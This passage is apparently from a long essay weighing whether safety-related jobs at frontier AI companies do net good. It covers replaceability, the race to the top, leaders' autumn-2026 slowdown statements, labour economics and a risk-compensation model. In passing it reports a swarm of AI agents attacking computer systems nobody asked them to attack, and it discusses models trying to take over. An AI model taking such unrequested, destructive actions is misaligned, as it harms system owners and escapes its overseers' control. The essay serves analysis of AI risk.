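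One commenter, who advises people thinking of leaving AI companies, said the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would already try to take reasonable precautions. This implies that another employee worried about AI risk may do the most good at the companies such people least want to join. Todd doubts that many could tolerate working there. He said most people who reject their employer's mission quit within a couple of years, and tend to become more like their colleagues while they stay. He wants applicants to have a concrete plan, and to be suspicious if they conclude that the most useful job in the world is at a famous company that pays very well. Still, he finds the idea of a top company with no worried staff "pretty scary".

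### What the company would do without the hire

In defending security jobs, Barnes is confident the work will be real because even a reckless company wants to keep its model from competitors. But the same motive means the company will pay for the work and hire someone else if one applicant declines. Who takes the job therefore matters less when the company's motive is stronger. 80,000 Hours considers replaceability too hard to model to be an important factor, but the good a person does by taking a job depends on what would happen if they declined it.

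The best answer is that the company wants less security than the world needs. It will guard against a rival copying its product because it would bear that loss itself. If a hostile government stole the model and used it in an attack, most of the loss would fall on other people, so the company has less reason to pay for protection against that. There is some evidence of this gap. A former OpenAI employee, commenting under *Ten people on the inside*, named better security as the clearest example of a safety policy the company should adopt. OpenAI staff also complained for years about its security practices, as described earlier, which suggests that self-interest alone hadn't produced good protection. On this account, a security hire does the most good by achieving protection the company wouldn't otherwise have bought, through unusual skill or by persuading managers to spend more, while an ordinary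 hire who carries out the existing plan adds much less.

The view also assumes that the company wouldn't have waited for better security before using the model. If it would have, security work prevents theft but also speeds up the race by letting the company use the model sooner.

After security, safeguards work has the strongest case for doing good at any employer. Blocking someone who wants help with a biological weapon does good whichever company owns the model, and even a careless company would rather avoid the scandal. But such a company has a weaker motive to do safeguards well than security, because filters that are too strict drive away paying customers, and a company in a hurry may do only enough to stay out of the news.

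The value of evaluation work depends much more on the employer. Test results protect people only if someone acts on them. If the company ignores bad results, they can still help if it publishes them and outsiders respond. 80,000 Hours recommends the job of a manager who checks the company's conduct against its safety framework, but that job also achieves little if the leadership doesn't care about the findings.

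Policy jobs that deal with governments have the weakest claim to doing good at any employer. A lobbyist advances the employer's position, so the value of the work depends on whether that position is good. 80,000 Hours refused to exempt communications for this reason. Someone who thinks a company is reckless could be justified in guarding its model weights and still have good reason not to speak for it in Congress.

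## The view that helping a careful company compete is worth the cost

Some people who worry about AI risk agree that security, evaluation, safeguards and policy staff help their company succeed, and count this in favour of the jobs, but only if the company is careful. They argue that if a careful company does well, its rivals copy its precautions and governments listen to it, so an engineer who helps it release a model on schedule may be doing good. Anthropic's leaders make this argument about Anthropic. Accepting this argument requires much more trust in the employer than accepting the case for security jobs.

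### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that not building AI gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety in what Amodei calls a "race to the top". The argument depends on commercial success because rivals won't copy a precaution that ruins the company that tries it.

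In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how other companies come to copy Anthropic's practices. They can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. They also compete with Anthropic for recruits, many of whom choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

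He refers to the practice only as "X", which makes the claim hard to check. The best-known candidate is the safety framework, since rivals soon adopted their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that applicants will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits value. Recruits can also read a published framework but can't easily tell how well a company controls access to its model weights, so competition for them may improve the documents more than the protections.

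Supporters also argue that a company at the frontier can influence norms and law. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had proved beyond doubt that AI was now a tool of global strategic importance. A company can't give governments that kind of evidence without building the model, so the influence comes with some of the harm critics object to.

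Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argues from this that Anthropic could pull others towards better practices from second place. He says Anthropic now encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, which is a poor trade if even the best company's precautions are woefully inadequate. His objection is strong against staying in first place but weaker against staying near the front, since nobody is likely to copy a company that has fallen far behind.

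### Ellen's history of the founders

Remmelt Ellen, whose case against safety research at these companies appeared earlier, has also written a history of Anthropic's founders. Ellen concludes that they were in effect "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for doing so.

Much of the history concerns their time at OpenAI and draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the model immediately, so that its lead would give it time to work on safety. His group also published its findings on how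 performance improves with more data, computing power and model size, from which competitors could learn where to invest.

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. DeepMind then put more resources into language models, and interest grew at Meta and in China. Google's leaders didn't fully commit until ChatGPT alarmed them. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

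The reluctance at Google is decent evidence that others wouldn't have done the same thing right away. It's less clear how much of the speed-up to attribute to Anthropic's future founders, because OpenAI's other leaders also wanted to scale. Ellen acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the work, and says that the history isn't a balanced analysis.

Most of these events happened before Anthropic existed, and they involved people building models, so they are weak evidence about a safeguards analyst hired in 2026. But they do count against the idea of getting ahead first and being careful later. OpenAI used its lead to release products, and its rivals sped up to catch it.

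### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith shares many of the critics' fears but joined Anthropic anyway, to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. In November 2025, he explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had led research on the risks of advanced AI. Most of his reasoning would also apply to the four roles, though his new job is not one of them.

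Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks Anthropic is not immune to the pressures of the race, and says it could itself cause human extinction. In his view, no company has a plan for superintelligence that a prudent civilisation would accept. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which he summarised as getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk, and that the only viable excuse for trying to build it is that someone else might do so anyway.

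He still considers Anthropic net positive in expectation. A frontier company can do some useful work better than outsiders can, such as studying alarming behaviour in the most capable models, setting an example for the industry, and giving credible warnings. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do this work, and that the benefits outweigh its contribution to the race. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

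Carlsmith recognises that this thought experiment depends on its assumptions, including what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist. Some of them might be working for governments or independent evaluators. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would badly damage its business. This weakens the case considerably, because the most important things a careful company could do, such as withholding its best model or leaving the race, are likely to be very expensive.

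Carlsmith thinks a job at a harmful company can still be worth taking, so the decision to join Anthropic doesn't depend on whether the company is net positive. The first guess should be that a new employee strengthens whatever effect the organisation already has, but someone's own work can do enough good to outweigh this. His examples are people he knows who do alignment research at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, and he relies partly on intuition that they are right to be there. Someone could defend an evaluator at a much worse company the same way, but would have to show that the evaluator's own work did good.

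Carlsmith was less comfortable about how many safety-minded people already work at Anthropic. Concentrating them there may produce groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and take talent from places that need it more. He said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" because his job was much more useful at Anthropic. A good security engineer could do similar work at several companies, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

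### Endorsement and equity

Carlsmith also considers the worry that by joining he signals to the public that the company deserves more trust than it does. He accepts that his choice sends some signal, because he feels more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some competitors. He published his reasons partly to make clear how limited his endorsement was. He suspected that he worried more about misalignment than most of his future colleagues and would probably push harder for regulation. Anthropic had also agreed that he could write freely about AI if he made clear that he spoke for himself, though he needed approval to write about his work there.

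That's a reasonable answer for a well-known writer. Few security engineers have readers who would notice a disclaimer, though few have a reputation that would reassure anyone either. A policy employee who represents the company can't disown its position while presenting it to a senator. One commenter observed that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's fears, but that these fears didn't appear to guide the company's official lobbying. The commenter suggested that staff ask the policy team and leadership why.

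The longest exchange under the post was about shares in the company. A commenter whom Carlsmith addressed as Adam thought that people who assess a model's safety should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by finding it unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions, and that they couldn't remember thinking about it when arguing for something commercially costly. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a fair worry for outsiders to have, but thought that friends, status and the pleasure of being an insider distorted their own judgement far more.

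Some commenters thought that owning shares could make an employee's warning more persuasive, because the employee could tell colleagues that everyone, including the person giving the warning, would lose money by stopping. This might work inside the company, but it works badly outside, where many people already believe that talk of extinction is a sales technique.

Carlsmith said he would accept the equity for now and keep reconsidering. He wanted some of the money for donations, and some for his own freedom and possible family. He also thought many effective altruists should be glad Anthropic staff hold shares, depending on how much they give away and to whom. Another employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half to charity. That employee said Anthropic matched relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their equity.

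Large donations may do a lot of good, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, because someone who plans to give away a fortune still has a reason to want the company to prosper. The conflict varies by role. A theft of the weights would probably hurt the share price, so a security engineer who owns shares mostly gains by doing the job well. But an evaluator who owns shares may lose money by reporting results that could delay a launch. Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying safety staff cash equal in value to other employees' equity. This seems clearly better than the present arrangement for evaluators and the people who check compliance with the safety framework, although a large salary also gives people a reason to keep quiet.

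### When a careful company should stop

If a company's carefulness justifies helping it compete, there should be circumstances in which it would stop competing. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, gave a more detailed answer in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, though he was speaking for himself and wasn't trying to match Anthropic's framework.

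Karnofsky said he would see no good reason to pause, however capable the model was, if he had a strong enough case that it wasn't trying to take over and would do more good than harm. If the model could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would quit the race and do safety research. If nobody knew whether the model could take over or wanted to, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and consult his policy team and people with contacts at other companies. Announcing that the company was stopping because its model was unsafe might lead to serious regulation or persuade rivals to stop, but people might also laugh at the "doomers" while the race continued.

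This reasoning is a sensible way to weigh consequences, but it makes for a weak commitment. Companies will probably often face inconclusive evidence, because tests rarely settle what goals a model has. A company in that position can always say that its rivals would carry on without it, and its own policy staff will advise it on whether that's true. An evaluator who joined hoping that a bad result would stop a release should know that, under this reasoning, an alarming but inconclusive result only starts a political discussion.

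It therefore matters a great deal whether the leaders can be trusted with this discretion. Mikhail Samin argued in late 2025 that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. Samin alleges, among other things, that its leaders privately said they wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities but later did, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to keep the company to its mission, may be too weak to do it. Carlsmith had briefly addressed some of the same controversies, including pushing the frontier, revisions to the Responsible Scaling Policy and secret non-disparagement agreements, without claiming to have studied each in detail.

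Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. Past sacrifices are some evidence of good intentions, but they don't address Samin's point about what would force the company to keep a promise if its leaders changed their minds.

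### What the leaders said in autumn 2026

The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to back international work on tools for slowing down. Its signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter said that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki feared that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. He said OpenAI would withhold further scaling unilaterally if necessary, but that this wouldn't be enough. He also said OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but had other priorities, because it felt urgency about self-improving AI and AI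 that does alignment research. While he asked for a slowdown, his company was automating its research. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that on the same day OpenAI said its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human.

Amodei published his first pacing essay about a week later. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He had changed his mind because AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the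 risk. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and proposed that democratic countries and then the whole world coordinate on the pace of development.

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei asked for laws requiring tests and allowing the government to block dangerous models. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted this, as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, lists the other steps, which Amodei called experiments:

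- Anthropic will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help to develop more capable successors.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens who had already moved.
- Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

These steps support part of the race-to-the-top argument. Anthropic's leaders gave up something they could have had, and people paid attention because the company was at the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Amodei says that a White House accord has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement, so investors didn't punish it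 for caution, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

However, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. This is probably a slight underestimate. Lifland estimates from a model that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

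Amodei's appeal to government also shows the limits of competition on safety. A rival can adopt a popular practice to attract recruits without losing its place in the race, but it can't slow down without risking that place. Market pressure is weakest for slowing down, the precaution Amodei now considers necessary. Karpf objects to letting the industry set the pace when its current leader, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares and talking about a $30 trillion market. Amodei's November proposals would partly meet this objection by letting government agencies block models, but Congress would have to pass the proposals.

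Whether employees have influence also depends on the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe how OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which was made popular by the July letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed. The three deny being the source of a leak to the press, and say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts. This is their side of a disputed story, but anyone who takes a job for its influence has reason to ask what happened to employees who tried to use that influence before.

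On balance, the autumn's events strengthen the claim that a leading company can put slowing down on the political agenda. But they weaken the claim that its example will make the race safe without legislation, and so weaken the case for helping it stay ahead. The case for policy jobs now depends heavily on whether those staff help pass binding rules. The release pause makes the trade-off unusually direct for safeguards staff, because better classifiers would protect the public and also let Anthropic resume releasing frontier models. The staff transfers add a further complication, because if Anthropic can move people from building models to protecting them, an outsider who takes a security or safeguards job may allow one more researcher to keep building models.

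## How much labour one hire adds

A frontier AI company that hires a security engineer may not end up with more engineers than it would otherwise have had, because someone else might have taken the post.

Suppose a company has 50 security posts and more than enough good applicants to fill them. Anyone who joins takes a post that the next candidate would have filled, so the company gains only the difference between their output. If the new engineer does 20 percent more work than the runner-up would have, the gain is a fifth of a worker. Now suppose the company will hire every competent security engineer it can find. The new engineer takes nobody's place and adds a whole worker, minus the time colleagues spend on interviews and training.

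### The cases in between

Economists have a standard formula for how much employment rises when one more person becomes willing to do a kind of work:

added employment = d / (d + s)

Here d, the responsiveness of demand, is the percentage increase in the number of workers employers want when pay falls by 1 percent, and s, the responsiveness of supply, is the percentage increase in the number of willing workers when pay rises by 1 percent. One more willing worker makes recruitment slightly easier, so pay settles slightly lower. Employers then want a few more people, while a few who would have done the work decide it no longer pays enough. The formula gives the net effect of these two responses.

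With d = 1 and s = 0.5, the answer is 1 / 1.5, or two thirds. For every three people who become willing to do the work, employment rises by two and one other person does something else. These values are illustrative, since nobody appears to have estimated d or s for security or safeguards staff at AI companies. At the extremes, the formula gives zero if employers want a fixed number of people whatever the pay (d = 0), and close to one if they will hire any number at the going rate (d is very large).

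The formula counts only the number of workers, so differences in quality need a separate adjustment. A hire who does 1.2 times a typical colleague's work and displaces a third of a colleague adds 1.2 − 0.33, or about 0.87 of a typical colleague's work.

It also assumes that pay adjusts until everyone who can do the work and wants it at that pay has a job. That looks doubtful for some safety jobs. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a frontier company's safety team, says that many more people want to join such teams than the companies can take. An extra applicant then makes the queue longer, and by hiring them the company gains only the difference in quality between them and the person it would otherwise have hired. According to the post, that difference may or may not be large.

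If a company has approved a post but can't fill it, an applicant who accepts fills it sooner than it would otherwise have been filled. Suppose the post would have stayed empty for another six months, and the hire stays for three years and works 20 percent faster than the person the company would eventually have found. The hire does 3.6 worker-years of work, while the other person would have done 2.5 in the same period. The company gains 1.1 worker-years, or a bit more than a third of a worker for each year the hire stays.

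### Are the companies short of people?

80,000 Hours doubts that harmful work can be excused on the grounds that somebody else would do it anyway. Hiring rounds are imperfect, but an offer is some evidence that you would do the job better than the next candidate, which is a reason not to take a harmful job. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so more willing workers should mean more work done. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would happen without you.

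Pay is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can pay very well for a few posts and still turn away most applicants if a slightly better engineer is worth a lot to it. However, the companies could clearly afford more people. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year's spending would pay 100,000 engineers $400,000 each. If Anthropic has too few security engineers, it is probably because managers can't find suitable applicants or don't want a bigger team, rather than because the company lacks money.

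How easily a hire can be replaced must also vary between the four roles. The nuclear and explosives analysts that Axios described need practical expertise that few people have, so someone who declines such a job may leave it empty for months. Anthropic advertised these misuse-prevention jobs in July with salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s, and OpenAI offered between $295,000 and $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Engineers who can secure a large computing cluster are also scarce, though every large technology company employs some. Many people could probably replace a programme manager who compiles launch reviews. Jobs that deal with governments are closest to the fixed-headcount case, since a company that wants one lead for each region has no use for a second.

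Hiring someone also takes them away from other work. Axios concludes that talent is flocking to private companies instead of government, so a nuclear expert who joins Anthropic may leave a gap in a public agency. The companies also recruit from the organisations that check them. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 had been discussing a job there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That person received an offer and declined it, and METR had a colleague without the conflict review their work. Someone who leaves an independent evaluator for a similar job inside a company adds a whole worker to the company but may add little to safety work overall.

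### What the companies disclose

Better estimates would need figures that the companies don't appear to publish, such as how many staff work in each of the four roles, how long vacancies stay open and how many applicants are good enough to hire. Anthropic told Axios that it employs "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety, but didn't define that group or give a total. Its counterintelligence hiring more than doubled between 2025 and mid-November 2026, as described earlier, but the size of the team and the number of people who left can't be determined from new hires alone.

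The closest available figure for safety's share of the work is a share of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20. This doesn't show what share of staff work on safety, because one alignment researcher can keep thousands of chips busy, while an insider-threat investigator needs almost none.

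METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the outside evaluators the company has promised to admit will monitor such figures, but for now outsiders have only one company's estimate for one week.

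### Labour for safety and labour for capability

Even if a hire adds one full worker to a security team, that hire adds less than one full worker's labour to the next model. The objection that these jobs speed up the race applies only to the part of the work that ends up making models more capable.

One reply to that objection is that a single person can't matter much in so large a field. Suppose about 6,000 researchers are advancing AI and each contributes equally. One more adds a six-thousandth, which over a year brings progress forward by about an hour and a half. Even that is too high, because labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because engineering is only some of the labour. On that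 basis, an extra researcher brings progress forward by roughly half an hour a year.

Someone who fears extinction can't dismiss acceleration just because their own share of it is as small as half an hour. Suppose that one more year of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. Losing half an hour of that year would then raise the chance by about one in 1.75 million, which amounts to more than 4,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The figures are invented, and Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk would imply more expected deaths.

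But safety work can matter even if its benefits are just as small. Suppose a security engineer contributes 5 percent as much capability labour as a full-time capabilities researcher. On the same assumptions, the engineer only has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 35 million a year to make up for it. Safety teams are also much smaller than the field, so each hire increases their size by a larger proportion. If Anthropic's "hundreds" means 300, another hire increases its safety staff by a third of a percent, 20 times the proportional increase from adding one researcher to 6,000. A larger proportion doesn't guarantee a larger benefit, since the twentieth person to review the same access rules may find nothing. But for an ordinary hire whose work stays mostly within safety, I expect the safety benefit to outweigh the labour added to the race.

 

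The exceptions are jobs that affect many colleagues at once. At a company with 2,000 researchers working eight-hour days, a security engineer who saves each of them half a minute a day, perhaps with a faster login, adds about as much research time as two extra researchers. A new approval step that takes each researcher half a minute a day removes the same amount. Security work can therefore speed up research or slow it down, and the delays it causes may matter more than the hours the engineer works.

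### How safety work reaches capability teams

A hire speeds up AI development most directly by freeing other employees' time. Without specialists, the engineers who train and ship models would have to review access requests and build misuse filters themselves. The effect depends on whose time is freed. In its 2024 guidance, 80,000 Hours judged that training larger models does most to bring forward transformative AI, while fine-tuning and building applications do less. The line between these two kinds of work may have blurred since. Security staff often take work off the people who run training, whereas safeguards staff are more likely to relieve product engineers.

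Shared infrastructure is harder to separate from the job itself. An access system that protects model weights is also part of what researchers use to train the next model. Software that runs thousands of bioweapons questions can also run thousands of coding problems, and Anthropic's evaluation manager is responsible for both kinds of test. The tasks evaluators write can also become training material, because a task with an automatic scoring guide is close to what developers need for reinforcement learning.

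Finally, people change jobs within a company. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that a company may move safety staff to projects with less safety value, and that the staff may not notice. An evaluator who can design experiments and run large models could join a capabilities team more easily than a specialist in nuclear smuggling could. The companies don't appear to publish figures on internal moves. The largest known transfer of 2026, described earlier, moved Anthropic staff into safety work.

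The ratings below are judgements based on the job descriptions, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Role | Freed time | Shared infrastructure | Training material | Moves to capability teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | High for training staff, unless controls slow them down | High | Low | Moderate for infrastructure engineers, low for investigators |
| Evaluation | Moderate | High | High if colleagues train on the tasks | High |
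| Safeguards | Moderate, mostly for product staff | Moderate for engineers, low for analysts | Low to moderate | Moderate for engineers, low for analysts |
| Policy | Low | Very low | Very low | Low, except for technical policy researchers |

Evaluation adds the most to capability work by these routes, which counts against the advice that it's a safer choice than alignment research. An evaluator can limit this by testing only for dangerous abilities and not sharing the test tasks with training teams, if the employer allows it.

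### When AI does much of the work

All of this assumes that people produce progress, which is less true every month. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By September, Anthropic was saying that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

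The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including headcount. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

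There are good reasons to treat the number cautiously. The main public measurement is an index of benchmark scores, and the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent and attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI once extra computing power is counted. Researchers who work faster need more computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to supply it. Tadepalli's estimate assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

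Doubling the rate of overall progress would take a much larger increase in labour. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on both its software and the computing power used to train it. If the growth of training power hasn't sped up, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes roughly four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Cotra works at METR but wrote independently, without seeing the redacted evidence, and calls the figure very uncertain.

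The effect on the value of one hire depends on how AI adds the labour. If AI makes every employee ten times as productive, a new employee gets the same boost and still adds the same share of the total. If AI agents work more like extra staff, the new employee is one of ten times as many workers and adds a tenth of that share. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people, which suggests that headcount is no longer the main limit on its progress. That weakens the objection that a safety hire frees a colleague to build models, because one colleague's time matters less than it did.

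If an applicant turns down a job reviewing flagged accounts or writing routine tests, Claude may do much of the work instead of the runner-up. Companies will probably be slower to let AI handle an insider-threat investigation or a meeting with a senator. People in the more easily automated jobs may therefore add less than they would have two years ago, unless they use AI to cover far more cases.

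Google DeepMind also credits AI with some of its recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29. This is the company's own account, so it is weaker evidence than METR's outside assessment of Anthropic.

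When a safety hire frees engineers' time, the effect on the race depends on what limits the company's progress. The hire adds more if engineers' time is still a serious constraint. Where agents do more of the research, the limit may become how many agents the company can run without losing control of them. A security engineer who builds a secure environment for thousands of agents could then add far more capability labour than one with the same job title who investigates suspicious logins.

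## Whether making AI safer leads companies to take more risk

People in protective jobs can cause dangerous models to arrive sooner even if they do nothing to help build them. Their work may make executives more willing to take risks, which would offset some of the safety gained. This effect is called risk compensation.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of the safety equipment that the US government had begun requiring in new cars. He concluded that drivers had responded by driving more dangerously, which largely cancelled the benefit. Some of the added danger fell on pedestrians, whom the equipment did not protect. Many later studies, of cars and other things, found that people compensated little or not at all, though there is strong evidence of a large effect among NASCAR drivers. This response is easy to miss, because drivers may take years to notice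 that their cars have become safer.

### One company choosing how far to go

The economist Philip Trammell built a simple model of an AI company to show when safety work would backfire. He doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI.

People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S. The company sees how much they have done and then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. At C = 0 there is no risk of catastrophe. Above that, the chance of avoiding one is

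survival = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. Survival becomes less likely as C rises and more likely as S rises. If all goes well, the company's payoff is C + k. (Trammell measures C in units of the company's own benefit, so one more unit of C always adds one to the payoff.) A catastrophe gives a payoff of zero, so k is how much better the company's leaders think life without advanced AI is than a catastrophe. For most people k would be positive.

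The company wants the highest expected payoff:

expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Raising C a little increases the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and cuts the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The company keeps raising C until these are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its choice is therefore

C = S − k

unless S is smaller than k, in which case it stays at C = 0 and takes no risk.

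Suppose k = 1 and S = 2. The company chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or 61%. If safety researchers double S to 4, the company chooses C = 3, and survival falls to e^(−3/4), or 47%. Had it stayed at C = 1, survival would have risen to 78%. The company takes the greater risk because the larger payoff if it survives raises its expected payoff from 1.56 at C = 1 to 1.89 at C = 3.

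The result depends on k:

| k | C when S = 2 | Survival | C when S = 4 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 3 | 47% |
| 0 | 2 | 37% | 4 | 37% |
| −1 | 3 | 22% | 5 | 29% |

When k is zero, the leaders think life without advanced AI is as bad as a catastrophe, so the company raises C exactly in step with S and safety work has no effect on survival. When k is negative, they think life without advanced AI is worse than a catastrophe. Safety work then helps, because leaders this reckless were already taking so much risk that they increase it by a smaller proportion. Oddly, safety work helps only at the company with the most alarming values, though that company also has the worst survival odds in the table.

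Survival in this model depends only on the ratio of C to S, so safety work backfires when C rises by a larger percentage than S does. In the example with k = 1, S doubled and C tripled. If the company had raised C by only 50%, to 1.5, the increase would have offset part of the gain from doubling S, but survival would still have risen from 61% to 69%. Evidence that a company takes more risk when it feels safer therefore does not by itself show that the safety work did harm.

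Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper may buy many more of them and fewer potatoes. Safety work lets a company have more capability for the same risk, and the company may add so much capability that its chance of survival falls. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes.

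### Whether the company is holding back

Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further safety work made each flight much less dangerous, because there was little to gain from flying recklessly. Trammell's basic model leaves this out because it assumes the company can keep gaining from more capability without limit. In a more realistic version, technology and cost set the highest useful level of capability at any given time, and the company stops there even if it has no safety worries.

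With k = 1 and a limit of C = 3, survival falls from 100% to 47% as S rises from 1 to 4. Safety work does harm while fear is holding the company well below its limit, because the company responds by taking more risk. Once it reaches the limit, it can't take any more risk, so further safety work raises survival, to 78% by S = 12.

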